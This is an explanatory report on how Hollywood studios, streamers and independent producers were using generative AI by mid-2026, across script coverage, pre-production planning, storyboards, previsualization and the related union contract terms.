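# Where Hollywood was using AI in film-making by August 2026

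## The Economist's report and the stages of making a film

Film-makers have used computers to create and alter images for decades. Since the early 2020s they have also had generative AI models, which produce new text, images, video or sound. By the summer of 2026 some American producers and streaming companies were using their output in released films and series. "Hollywood" here includes the five old studios (Disney, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros), Netflix and Amazon, independent producers, and the specialist companies that make effects and sound for all of them.

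On 4 August 2026 the British weekly The Economist took stock of the subject in *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. AI, it reported, was "quietly playing a growing role in every aspect of film-making", and it named four stages: script development, production planning, shot generation and editing. Stenlund (2026), in *Hollywood har gått in i AI-eran*, a Swedish summary that appeared the same day, credited the claim to several people in the industry, but The Economist had made it in its own voice and named nobody for it. Its main examples were these:

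- *Young Washington*, a 2026 feature film: the director, Jon Erwin, used AI to lay a raging torrent over a 50-foot trench, which spared his actors a risky stunt.
- *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series of 2025: Netflix simulated a collapsing building, its first use of generative AI in film-making.
- *The American Experiment*, a Netflix documentary series: 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, including historical battles, which Netflix's co-chief Ted Sarandos said took half the time and half the money of other options.
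- A ten-second clip of British police arresting Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor: her creator, Eline van der Velden, made it in four minutes for The Economist and put the same scene at half a day on location, though a professional version would have needed more takes.
- Old television series for phones: a Los Angeles startup, Social Department, slices them into scenes for social media and turns horizontal pictures into vertical ones.
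- *Punky Duck*, an AI-supported animated series: Amazon MGM approved it in May, and two days later its director dropped it after receiving death threats.

The Economist's examples cover the four stages unevenly. The first three are all shot generation, and so is the police clip, which was a demonstration for a journalist. The closest example to editing is the reworking of old series, which happens long after the original editors have finished. The Economist gave no example of script development or production planning. Its claim about the four stages may still be right. In eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP two weeks earlier, Netflix appears to be using AI mainly at the edges of production, from visualising a concept early on to adjusting colour after filming. This is some independent evidence that AI is used in planning, but not in script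 development.

Much of the rest of the article was about money. In March Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI production company led by the actor and director Ben Affleck, for almost $600m; eNCA reported a price of $587m and a staff of fewer than 20. In June Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, invested about $75m in the independent studio A24 as part of a partnership to develop AI tools. These sums are good evidence of what buyers expect from the technology, but rather poor evidence of what it does on a working film.

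The Economist found "little evidence that AI is about to replace humans on the red carpet". That finding is about stars and doesn't cover what happens to background actors, stunt performers, voice actors and crew. In *Young Washington*, for example, the cast includes an Oscar winner, Ben Kingsley, and Erwin insists that actors drive all the performances. But without AI, a water-effects crew or a team of digital artists would have created the torrent in the trench. AFP's reporter left open how many technicians, actors and camera operators film-makers would need in future.

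The article also cites Peter Woodbridge, who, with John O'Hare, wrote *Dream Machine* (2026), a book on AI and the creative economy. He said many studios take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to AI. This is one observer's impression, not a count of studios. If he is right, the examples that reach the press understate how much studios use AI, and probably come mostly from the people least worried about being caught.

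The article omits two large uses of AI, dubbing (replacing a film's dialogue with speech in another language) and de-aging (making an actor look younger). The Hindustan Times ran the piece a day later as *Hollywood is entering its AI era* (2026) and added a picture whose caption identifies "an AI-resurrected Val Kilmer" in a forthcoming film, *As Deep As The Grave*, but the text never mentions Kilmer. Evidence on dubbing and de-aging therefore has to come from other reporting, some of it much older. *Writers strike* (Dalton, 2023), an Associated Press explainer, already cited the de-aged Harrison Ford in that year's Indiana Jones film.

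### From script to release

A film starts as a script. A writer sells it to a producer or studio, or a studio hires a writer to adapt a book or rework somebody else's draft. Studios receive far more scripts than executives can read, so they pay readers to write script coverage, which includes a summary of a few pages, an assessment, and usually a verdict on whether to consider the script further. Executives use the coverage to choose what to read themselves. Writers, often new ones, then rewrite the script until someone agrees to pay for the film.

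Pre-production is the work between that agreement and the first day of filming. A line producer draws up the budget. The first assistant director goes through the script scene by scene, lists every actor, prop, vehicle and effect that each scene needs, and builds a schedule that groups scenes by location and actors' availability, with little regard to story order. Casting directors look for actors, location managers look for places to film, and the production designer plans the sets. Storyboard artists draw the important scenes shot by shot. For expensive sequences, another team makes a previsualization, or previs, a rough moving version that lets the director settle the camera work, action and cost before anyone builds anything.

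Production is the filming, and each day is expensive because so many people are on the payroll at once. The director works with the actors. The cinematographer decides on light and lenses, while camera operators, electricians, sound recordists, costume and make-up artists and a stunt coordinator handle their own parts of the shot. Background actors fill streets and stadiums. On films with many effects, a supervisor also measures the set and photographs the light so that artists can match it months later.

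Those artists make the visual effects (VFX), the images that a production creates or alters after filming and combines with the footage. Suppose a scene needs a river, but the actor was filmed in a dry trench. Conventionally, one artist works out how the camera moved, so that anything added to the shot stays in place. Another does the rotoscoping, which means tracing the actor frame by frame to separate him from the background, so that water can pass both behind and in front of him. At the usual 24 frames a second, a ten-second shot has 240 frames to trace. Other artists simulate the water and light it, and a compositor combines all the layers into one picture. Erwin had roughly this problem with the trench in *Young Washington*.

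Editing usually begins during filming. The editor and assistants sort the takes, assemble a rough version, and recut it with the director and the studio until everyone accepts the order and length of the shots. Sound editors clean the dialogue and add sounds such as footsteps, doors and weather. Actors re-record lines that the microphones didn't pick up, a composer writes the score, and mixers balance all the sound. A colourist evens out colour and brightness so that shots from different days match. Effects, editing, sound and colour make up post-production, which produces the final footage, meaning the images that audiences see, as opposed to drafts and planning material.

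Translators write subtitles for foreign audiences. Dubbing takes more people. An adapter rewrites the translated lines to fit the timing and lip movements, voice actors record them under a dubbing director, and a mixer lays the new voices over the original music and effects. The distributor then releases the film to cinemas or streaming services, and a marketing department cuts trailers and clips. The phone-sized scenes from Social Department belong to this last stage.

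The four stages in The Economist's list fit this sequence only loosely. Script development and production planning match the first two steps, and editing is one part of post-production. Shot generation has no traditional place in the order, because a generated shot can replace a day's filming, effects work, or both. The order can also change. Erwin's company and the AI firm Luma have developed a process in which, according to eNCA, an AI-generated backdrop can appear behind the actors minutes after they finish a take. The director can then see work that used to arrive months later and reshoot on the spot.

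### Two meanings of "uses AI"

Effects artists were using machine learning, software that learns a task from examples, well before generative models became useful to them. It helped them follow an object through a shot, find the edge of a person against a background, or clean up a grainy picture, but what the audience saw still came from a camera or an artist. A generative model learns what pictures tend to look like from an enormous number of images or clips. Given a written prompt, a still or some footage, it produces things that nobody filmed, drew or modelled. Some other software also makes new images without being generative AI in this sense. Michigan Public (2023) recalled that the producers of *Lord of the Rings* and *Game of Thrones* created their armies with crowd software. In software of that type, artists design the fighters and set the rules by which they move. The writers' union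 and the studios made much the same distinction in their 2023 contract, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints. The contract says generative AI "learns patterns from data and produces content", and excludes from the term the "traditional AI" of computer graphics and effects, along with software for operations and analysis.

People often ignore the distinction. In a single sentence on how far AI had already spread through film-making, Dalton listed the de-aged Ford, the generated images that open the Disney series *Secret Invasion*, and Netflix's recommendations to subscribers, which change only the menu and not the films themselves. A count of films that "use AI" means very little unless the reader knows which kind of use was counted.

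### The 2023 strikes and the evidence since

Screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, mainly over pay, but also over AI, which was a new and unpredictable issue. Writers feared that studios would use AI to draft scripts and then hire writers at the lower fee for rewrites, or that they would lose credit to a machine. Their union asked for a ban on AI writing or rewriting scripts and on the use of members' work as training data. According to the union's table of the talks, WGA (2023), the studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead. Actors feared how studios would use their faces and voices. In *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update*, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day's work and use their likenesses forever. The studios called this a deliberate distortion and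 said that their offer required consent.

The writers' settlement that September let writers use AI if the company consented, barred companies from requiring it, and obliged companies to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026, says the 2026 contract keeps those terms and adds a duty to notify the union when a company licenses scripts for training commercial AI systems. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that actors ratified a new contract in June 2026 with rules on AI-generated performers. IATSE, the main union for film crews, took a milder line in 2023. According to Duke University's account of its principles, the union accepts AI as a tool for members, provided that none of them lose their jobs to it.

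Few companies volunteer details after a fight like that, and the available evidence about AI in film varies widely in quality. The most useful kind is the credited example, where a named person describes a named shot, as Erwin did, but it is also the most open to selection because people come forward about the shots that worked. Company disclosures cover more ground. The best known is Netflix's figure of roughly 300 titles in 2026, which Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026) quotes from a letter to shareholders. But Netflix decides what counts, and a title could qualify whether AI was used for one altered shot or a whole battle. Netflix also had good reason to talk up cheaper production to shareholders, since it released the figure with quarterly results that showed slowing growth. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares fell by as much as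 9% after hours.

Surveys can reach people who would never put out a press release, but the results depend on who replies and what each respondent counts as AI. Insiders' remarks are quick to collect but hard to check. For example, Yoland Yan, co-founder of ComfyUI, a company that helps studios manage different AI tools, told the Los Angeles Times that many studios hire for AI and never mention it in public. His work puts him in a good position to know, but it also gives him a commercial interest in saying so.

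Job advertisements are in some ways more trustworthy evidence, because a studio that offers a salary has committed money. In late June 2026 the Los Angeles Times collected the big studios' public postings, using a program it had built with an AI coding tool. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza* (Bahamonde, 2026) reports that nearly 30 of 250 vacancies were connected to AI. According to the longer extracts in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people for creative work, including effects, animation, sound and dubbing, while Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros and Sony seemed to want AI for marketing, distribution and audience analysis. In one advertisement, Disney asked for significant experience with ComfyUI's software and offered between $158,800 and $205,400 a year,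 which is hard to square with AFP's description of the old studios as officially on the sidelines.

None of the job postings was for work on AI that writes scripts or creates actors. This is consistent with what The Economist found about actors. It is weaker evidence about scripts, because a studio's readers can paste a screenplay into a chatbot without the studio hiring anyone.

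## Script development

Nearly all AI work on scripts relies on large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in text (an instruction, a screenplay, or both) and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. The same model can therefore summarise a script, suggest an ending and rewrite a speech. These tasks differ mainly in what a person has to supply and how easy the result is to check.

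| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The whole script and a template for the report | A summary, notes and often a score | An assistant or executive, if either opens the script |
| Research | A question, such as how a coroner worked in 1950 | An answer, sometimes with links | The writer, against other sources |
| Outlining | A premise, characters, perhaps half an outline | Lists of scenes or alternative turns of plot | The writer |
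| Drafting dialogue | Notes on the characters and the scene, earlier pages | A scene, or several versions of a speech | The writer, then whoever commissioned the script |
| Revising | A draft and a set of notes | Altered pages, or a list of the notes that a new draft follows | The writer or a development executive |
| Forecasting an audience | The script, a possible cast, data on past films | Likely viewers, similar films, expected takings | Producers and financiers, though the real test is the release |

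### Machine coverage of a 110-page script

When a producer's office uses AI coverage software, an assistant typically uploads the script as a file. The software extracts the scene headings, description and dialogue, which come to some 20,000 words for a 110-page script, and passes them to a language model with instructions for the report. The companies that sell this software are often tiny. In Variety's podcast *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025), the reporter Gene Maddaus described teams of three or four people who put an interface for screenplays on top of a standard model. His examples included ScriptSense and Greenlight.

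The report opens with a one- or two-sentence description of the film, called a logline, and a plot summary. According to Lidsky, in *Hollywood Is Deploying AI For Script Evaluations*, both take minutes to produce but can include details that aren't in the script. These errors are hard to spot because they are plausible. If two sisters in the script never make up, the summary may say they do, because that is how most stories of this kind end. Only somebody who had read the script would notice, and the producer paid for the report to avoid reading it. Calvisi, in *AI Script Coverage*, complains that the people selling these reports haven't read the script either, so they can't correct the report or answer questions about it.

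Notes on character and plot come next. For the funeral-home script, they might list what each sister wants and point out that the main conflict starts late. Holly Sklar, who has read scripts for Warner Bros for more than two decades, told Sneider in *What's The Story?* that AI services can compare a script with the standard advice in screenwriting books but can't tell whether the writing is any good. The services are also likely to misjudge tone. In a deadpan comedy, the flat speech at the graveside is the joke, but a report could easily criticize the scene for lacking emotion.

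Many reports then give a score, which may be too high. The Writers Guild's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* warns members that many AI models tend towards flattery. There is little direct evidence of inflated coverage scores, though, and at least one product doesn't seem to inflate them. Quilty, a service that combines 12 AI models, gives scripts an average of 62.4 out of 100, according to Variety's *Quilty, Giovanni Entertainment Strike Preferred-Look Deal*. Its ratings may instead be too uniform, since most scripts on its paid tier fall in the same "development" band, which doesn't help an executive choose among them.

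Scores can also change between runs. In *I Tested Whether Screenwriters Are Using AI Right Now*, the pseudonymous analyst Entertainment Strategy Guy asked a chatbot to rate a set of scripts for signs of AI writing, then repeated the analysis and got completely different results. Coverage scores may be steadier, because they rate quality instead. A producer could check by submitting the same script twice.

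Finally, the producer decides whether to decline the script, read it, or ask a person for a second opinion. Overrating a script wastes an afternoon of someone's time, whereas the error goes unnoticed if the report underrates a script and nobody reads it.

### Tests against human readers

The most direct test comes from story analysts, the full-time studio readers whose jobs are at stake. Through their union, the Editors Guild, analysts compared human coverage with coverage from several AI programs, section by section. Variety's Maddaus reported in October 2025 that the programs wrote loglines as well as the humans did, and maybe better. The AI summaries were passable, though perhaps slightly below professional standard. The AI notes were far worse, especially on whether a script offered anything new.

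Maddaus gave no scores in the interview and didn't say how many scripts the analysts used. The analysts were also judging software that might replace them, which could have biased them against it. But they had no obvious motive to concede that it did well on loglines, so the general pattern is easier to believe.

Academic research offers measurements, but of an easier task. *CML-Bench* (2025) describes an automated system that scores scripts for coherent dialogue, consistent characters and a reasonable plot. To check it, ten people rated excerpts from five films on the same three qualities. Their average ratings and the system's had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put everything in the same order. That is a strong match, though on very few films. But a script can have all three qualities and still be dull, and none of them covers originality, which the story analysts found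 the AI programs unable to judge.

### Research, outlines, dialogue and rewrites

Research is probably the least contentious use. When the 2023 writers' agreement came out, a writer explaining it in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said that every writer he knew loathed AI, but that he could imagine some of it counting as research one day. AI's answers need checking. The guild's guide cites OpenAI's own error rates for GPT-5, a 2025 model, of 10% with web access and 47% without.

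An outline has to set up an ending that resolves the earlier scenes, and models have had trouble with that. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max on continuing existing film scripts. Both models scored low on closing the story. However, another language model did the scoring, and the researchers left a blind test with professional screenwriters for later.

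In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared human-written episodes with versions from an AI system that drew on a trained library of writing skills. They preferred the human script in 47 of 75 judgments and the AI script in 21, and called 7 a tie. That is quite a good result for a first draft, but too weak for the system to replace human writers. The AI scripts lost by a wider margin when the library was empty. When readers preferred the human script to the AI script written with the trained library, their most common complaint was about dialogue.

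The result may also depend heavily on who is judging. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a much larger test, on prose rather than scripts, with 28 readers trained on creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers. When models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers favoured human writing six- to eight-fold. The general readers thought the AI text was better written, though they hardly agreed with one another. If the same is true of scripts, an executive may accept pages that a story analyst would reject. The paper also found that AI trained on copyrighted books beat expert human writers, so the trained readers' verdict on prompted models does not set a fixed limit on what AI can write.

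Revising a script includes checking new drafts against notes and repairing weak pages. The Ankler, a trade publication, describes a feature that lets producers check a draft against a list of notes within minutes. This is close to summarising, which models do well. To test repair, Entertainment Strategy Guy had a chatbot write a detective scene and found a simile, metaphor or personification in every sentence. When he asked it to remove the similes, the result was lifeless, and he concluded that writing the scene himself would have been quicker. Drafts from later models may need less repair, but any estimate of what an AI draft saves should account for the time spent rewriting it.

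### Forecasting an audience

Forecasting software compares a script and its possible cast with data about earlier films. Some of it only predicts and classifies, so it isn't generative AI, but newer products such as Callaia, from the AI company Cinelytic, combine the two. According to LAist, Callaia produces a report of more than 35 pages with script coverage, comparable films, casting recommendations and a plan for the cinema release. LAist found the tool promising but saw limitations in its casting recommendations and release plans.

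Zalipour (2026) worked on the script of *Come Together*, a German–New Zealand feature, while the film-makers used a Swiss forecasting system on it. In *AI at the Greenlight*, she identifies three dangers: flattened creative choices, formulaic feedback and blind spots. One film can't show how common they are, but the first two follow from the method, since a forecast based on past films offers little information about a script that resembles none of them. The forecasts are also difficult to check against takings, because a script that gets a bad forecast may never become a film.

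### Studio use and private use

From the outside, the big studios don't appear to be the main users of AI script coverage. In October 2025 Maddaus said that they weren't using it formally, but that independent producers and agencies definitely were. Companies that sell the tools told him that some story analysts used them secretly. None of the studio job advertisements from June 2026 were for script-writing AI. PYMNTS's *Lights, Camera, Algorithm as AI Joins the Film Crew* (2026) lists script coverage among Hollywood's uses of AI, but doesn't identify the users.

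Erik Barmack, who once ran international originals at Netflix and now has his own production company, writes in *AI Script Coverage* that his company uses AI to write coverage reports on about ten scripts a week. He estimates that this saves around three hours per script, or some 1,500 hours a year, but doesn't say whether that allows for time spent checking the reports. He says many large production companies also use AI for coverage. Lidsky's article gives a saving of 30 hours a week for a small company, but this is probably Barmack's estimate repeated, since the article summarises a piece in The Ankler, which also publishes Barmack.

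Writers also buy coverage, to find out how a script might fare before they send it out. Greenlight Coverage says on its *About Us* page that it has served more than 40,000 writers. In Script Magazine's *An AI Analyst Analysis*, a human analyst who works for private clients says a third of those clients, both writers and producers, have switched to AI.

It is much less clear how many professionals use chatbots for the writing itself. In February 2026 Janice Min, a former editor of The Hollywood Reporter, dared an interviewer to find a screenwriter facing a blank page who wasn't "talking to Claude or ChatGPT at the same time". This is an insider's impression, and Min also runs Ankler Media, whose paid newsletters include one on AI in Hollywood. Landymore, in *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They’re Using*, doubts her because artists tend to oppose AI and the writers had gone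 on strike partly over it. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Min claimed that people hide their use, and artists' public opposition to AI would give them a reason to.

Entertainment Strategy Guy looked for chatbot prose in scripts from the Black List, an annual list of the unproduced screenplays that film executives like most. He counted 41 words and phrases that chatbots overuse, such as "tapestry" and "whispers", and found them no more common in scripts from the 2022 to 2024 lists than in those from 2016 to 2020. Online AI detectors also didn't flag the one script that his chatbot had singled out, though he put less trust in them. The word count is decent evidence that leading screenwriters weren't pasting in chatbot prose by 2024. It can't detect writers who use a chatbot for research, try out an outline on it or rewrite every line it produces, and it doesn't cover the two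 years since. He and Min could both be right, because Min was describing conversation with a chatbot.

His editor, who spent more than ten years as a studio reader, ranked AI-written scripts above those of beginners and below those of professionals. That would make full-script generators most attractive to amateurs and to companies that need a lot of cheap material. Screenburn, which opened to a wider public in December 2026, has fit this pattern so far. Its founders promise scripts within hours, according to C21Media's *Writing ‘due an AI update’ say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026). Its trial version attracted 600 writers and five studios that make microdramas, which are serials in very short episodes. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, was unimpressed and compared the 600 writers with the 21,000 members of the two Writers Guilds. Even if all 600 were members, they would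 make up less than 3% of the total.

### The Writers Guild's terms

The 2023 agreement doesn't stop a studio from generating a script, but it removes much of the financial reason to do so. According to the WGA, AI can't be a writer under the agreement, and its output isn't "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce. If a studio hires a writer to fix a generated screenplay, it must tell her that AI generated it and treat her as the first writer, so it can't pay her the lower fee for a rewrite. Unlike a novel, the generated draft doesn't count as source material, so it can't reduce her credit or the special rights that go with an original script.

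WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* says more bluntly that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". But companies may still give writers AI-written text to work with, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump.

Companies must also disclose AI-generated notes, according to the guild's guide. The duty applies to material that a company gives a writer, so it seems to exclude coverage that executives don't share with the writer. A studio could then reject a script because of an AI-generated report without telling the writer that it had used AI.

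*Business Musings* (2023), a column about the business of writing, quotes the contract's rule that writers need the company's consent before they use AI. The company can refuse any use, including one that might weaken its copyright. A writer on a studio assignment who consults a chatbot without asking therefore breaks the contract. The company's AI policies also apply when it buys a finished script from a professional.

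The 2026 agreement, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps these terms and adds only a duty to notify the guild about training licences. According to WGA's summary, the duty also covers films and series based on writers' scripts, and the guild can ask to discuss a licence, including any pay for writers. The summary mentions no right to block a licence and no guaranteed payment. Jackson Lewis, another law firm, says the duty covers licences to third parties for AI systems that the public can buy. On that reading, a studio could train a private tool on scripts it already owns without notifying the guild.

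The guild also advises members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for.

### Readers and assistants

The argument that AI will reduce the number of readers and assistants rests largely on the time it saves. A story analyst typically covers one script a day, according to Sneider, while software takes minutes. Barmack's 1,500 hours are about three-quarters of a full-time job, at a company he calls small. Employers can reduce this work without dismissing anyone, by leaving an assistant's post empty or no longer sending scripts to freelance readers, whom the Editors Guild doesn't represent. Readers whose bosses mainly want to know which scripts to skip can be replaced even if the software writes poor notes. Maddaus also reported a fear that executives who used AI throughout school will think it normal to use it in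 script development.

The opposing argument is that, with so many scripts to read, the hours saved on summaries may go into covering more of them or reading the promising ones properly. Even Barmack, who set up his company to run on as little overhead as possible, says that AI coverage doesn't remove the need for talented assistants. Senior studio analysts told Maddaus that executives rely on their judgment and wouldn't want a computer instead. AI may also increase the number of scripts to read. Entertainment Strategy Guy guesses that tens of thousands of amateurs already write with chatbots, and their scripts no longer have the clumsy sentences that used to give a beginner away on page one.

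The first case looks stronger for freelancers and small companies. The analyst who lost a third of her clients is only one person, but the software competes directly with what she sells. Staff analysts at the studios seem safer for now, because their employers had not formally adopted the tools by late 2025 and software is worst at writing the notes. Their numbers may fall anyway. An analyst at Universal said in Sneider's article that mergers had already shrunk story departments and put people out of work. Job losses among readers therefore wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

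## Production planning, storyboards and previsualization

Once a company agrees to pay for a film, the first assistant director starts the planning by making a scene-by-scene list, known as the breakdown, which the schedule and budget depend on. Meanwhile, artists make concept art, which shows how places, costumes or creatures might look, and then storyboards and previs. Their work can also change the plan. If the previs shows that a shot needs a crane, someone has to add the crane to the breakdown and find time and money for it.

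AI tools exist for all six steps. Language models read the script for the breakdown, while image and video models make the pictures. To see what they contribute, take an invented comedy about two sisters who run a funeral home, and this half-page from it:

> Rain. A hearse is stuck in the mud at the cemetery gate. RUTH, in her late mother's black coat, pushes from behind. Her sister NELL sits at the wheel, eating a sandwich. Six mourners watch from under umbrellas. The wheels spin and cover Ruth in mud. Nell leans out: "Did that help?" The hearse lurches forward, and its rear door swings open.

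### Breakdown, schedule and budget

An assistant uploads the script, and the software tags the elements in each scene by category. For the hearse scene the result might look like this:

| Category | What the software would probably tag | What a person might have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | Ruth, Nell, six mourners | A stunt driver, because an actor stands right behind the hearse |
| Costume | Black coat | Several identical coats, one for each muddy take |
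| Props | Sandwich, umbrellas | The coffin, which the script never mentions |
| Vehicle | Hearse | A winch to make it lurch on cue |
| Effects | Rain, mud | Rain machines and a water supply |
| Location | Cemetery gate | An owner who will let the crew ruin the grass |

A good language model might infer from the open door that the scene needs a coffin, but it is much less likely to predict how many takes this director likes, which determines how many coats the production needs. These omissions are easy to fix in the office but expensive on the day of the shoot, when the whole crew would have to wait while someone found the missing item.

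The accuracy figures come from the companies that sell the software. SourceForge, a software directory, lists the breakdown program Filmustage with "up to 86% accuracy" and results in one minute. The listing doesn't explain how accuracy was measured, and "up to" makes the figure a best case. If it means that 86 of every 100 elements are right, a feature with 1,000 elements would need about 140 corrections, and someone would have to reread the whole script to find anything the software had missed. The Production Shelf's *Filmustage Review*, weak evidence because it is unsigned, says a breakdown by hand takes two to three full days and quotes the company's promise of "80% faster breakdowns". If that means 80% less time, three to five hours of work would remain, nearly all of it checking, since the software needs only minutes.

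AI script breakdowns weren't yet standard in the autumn of 2026. Filmustage's *Script Breakdown Software in 2026* (2026) compares seven programs and finds that only three use AI to tag more than characters: Filmustage, Yamdu and Gorilla. Yamdu's AI suggestions are still a trial feature, and each department has to confirm them. Gorilla's users also accept or reject its AI's suggestions. Movie Magic Scheduling has no AI breakdown at all. Filmustage gains from finding its rivals behind, though it says it took the facts from their websites. Filmustage also exports its results to Movie Magic, which it calls an industry standard, so a production can use AI for the first pass and keep its usual scheduling program.

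The schedule needs an estimate of how long each scene will take to film. At four pages per 12-hour day, half a page would get 90 minutes. This scene needs much longer because after every muddy take, the crew has to clean Ruth, change her coat, pull the hearse back and repair the ground. At 25 minutes each, six takes of that one shot would use up two and a half hours, so a first assistant director would probably set aside half a day.

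StudioBinder, another planning program, advertises AI that helps set the order of filming by grouping scenes by location and checking when actors are free. Ordinary software can do this sorting too. Such a program would sensibly schedule the hearse scene and a burial at the same cemetery for the same day. But if the crew films the hearse scene first, the hearse will churn up grass that has to look untouched at the burial. Someone who has filmed in mud before will schedule the burial first.

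Errors in the schedule carry over into the budget. Filmustage's *Use Cases* describes a draft estimate, based on the breakdown, that line producers can use as a starting point for discussion. On a film that costs $200,000 a day, excluding coats and rain effects, the scene would cost $25,000 if it took 90 minutes to shoot and $100,000 if it took half a day.

### Concept art, storyboards and a rough moving version

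With an image model, a director could try a cemetery gate in 30 styles in an afternoon and pick two or three to discuss. The location manager then knows what kind of gate to look for, and the production designer can work out what to build if there isn't one. Somebody has to check that the gate is practical, since its ironwork might cost more than the rest of the scene, or it might be too narrow for a hearse.

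The storyboard might have four frames: the mourners and the hearse from a distance, Nell through the windscreen, Ruth behind the wheels, and the open rear door. A common problem is that the hearse becomes a different model between frames, or Ruth's coat gains a row of buttons. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build character consistent storyboards using Amazon Nova in Amazon Bedrock* recommends a prompt template in which every prompt opens with the same words about the medium, such as a graphic novel, then repeats the same description of the character, and closes with the same details of line and colour. But Ruth has to be clean in the first frame and filthy in the last, so a person must edit her description as the scene goes on and make sure that the mud doesn't disappear.

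Some frames also show the scene from places where no camera could go. Ruth's frame might show her through the gap between the hearse and the gatepost. If the gate is three metres wide and the hearse two, the gap is only half a metre on each side, which is unsafe for a camera operator when the hearse is about to lurch. A human storyboard artist can make the same mistake, but can also ask how wide the gate is.

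The cinematographer usually has to solve such problems, so it helps if they look at the frames with the director. *CineVision* (2025) describes a system that turns a script into storyboard images and lets the two adjust the lighting, characters and visual style. In a laboratory study, 24 participants finished their tasks faster with it than with two other methods and found it easier to use. This is decent evidence that such tools speed up early conversations, especially between people who haven't worked together before, but it doesn't show that the frames could be filmed.

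Previs then adds movement, for example by having a video model turn each storyboard frame into a short clip. In *aivs*, Arrow (2026) describes building a small studio program that does this. His test scene has a couple stranded beside a station wagon, and he found that a video model left to decide where everyone stands can produce "a man walking through a car". His program therefore has an AI agent, Codex, plan the shots first. An image model draws the opening frame of each shot, and Codex inspects the frames before writing directions for the movement. Arrow is one developer, not a Hollywood studio, but a studio using a video model this way could just as easily get the same error.

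The other way is to start from a rough 3D scene, with simple shapes for the hearse, the gate and the sisters, and use the video model only to make it look like a film. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) combines 3D scenes, detailed character movement and generated video in this way. Film-makers who tried the system could set up scenes easily and refine them step by step, but they struggled with delays and inconsistent images, and some feared it would displace people. A 3D scene suits the hearse better because it has real distances, provided someone has measured the gate. The director would then see the half-metre gap and could move the camera or ask for a removable gatepost, which would be added to the breakdown along with a carpenter to build it.

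### What the studios have disclosed

The clearest example of a big company using AI in planning is *Billionaires' Bunker*, a Spanish series released by Netflix. According to Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), its producers used several generative AI tools in pre-production, including previs "to explore wardrobe and set designs". Netflix didn't say whether AI had designed any costume or set that viewers saw, and it named no designer, scene or saving, so it is unclear how much difference the tools made.

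In a July 2026 letter, Netflix (2026) told shareholders that its creative partners were using generative AI at every step "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery". Netflix put the number of titles involved at roughly 300 but did not say how many of them used AI in planning. Most of the work was in post-production, and the three titles Netflix named had all used AI for complex sequences such as battles and crowds.

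In *Lights, camera, algorithm*, from the consultancy McKinsey, Alec Wrubel says that AI has most of its effect on cost and productivity in pre-production, and lists storyboards, script breakdowns, budgeting and shot planning among its uses. Executives interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* said AI use was further along in development and pre-production than in later stages. They saw potential productivity gains of 5 to 10% in particular uses, and expected to extend their use of AI to filming and post-production over the next five years.

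The two accounts may be compatible, because Netflix was describing where its AI work was concentrated and McKinsey was describing where the industry was saving money. Company counts may also miss a director who makes AI storyboards on a laptop. But Netflix is the better source on its own use of AI, which was already more concentrated in post-production by mid-2026.

A24 is developing a storyboard tool as one of the early projects of its partnership with Google DeepMind. The partnership came with a $75m investment, which gave Google its first stake in a film studio. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* reports that the agreement runs for several years and leaves A24 free to use other companies' tools. A24's film-makers can use DeepMind's research infrastructure, and DeepMind gets their feedback. Google gets no access to A24's library of films and series, so it can't train models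 on them.

Scott Belsky, who leads A24's technology division, complained that most AI developers sell their products as a way to make films cheaper and faster rather than better. According to Engadget's *A24 takes on Google money to build AI tools*, another A24 representative promised that the tools wouldn't resemble "the prompted generative type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. Google's announcement is vaguer, giving no sum and saying that the goals and technical results will evolve. The partnership is therefore good evidence that A24 wants AI storyboards, but not that any A24 film has used them. Some of the studio's admirers disliked the partnership. According to The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* (2026), A24's head of communications, Sophia Shin, defended it by saying that the company would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines".

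Amazon's AI tools cover planning as well as later stages of production. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* describes Project Nara, which connects AI agents to 3D programs such as Maya and Blender and to Unreal Engine, software originally made for games. Amazon hopes the project will reduce the inconsistent characters and continuity breaks that make generated storyboards and previs hard to use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon’s AI Push Moves into Hollywood’s Production Pipeline* cites a Reuters report that Amazon's AI tools were meant to support pre-production and post-production. Project Nara also supports live-action films, according to TVBEurope's *AWS provides infrastructure for Amazon MGM Studios' new AI animated projects*, but the productions announced with it were three animated series. Each team had five weeks to make a pilot. In animation,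 a rough 3D scene can gradually become the finished picture, so these series are limited evidence of how Amazon plans a film with actors.

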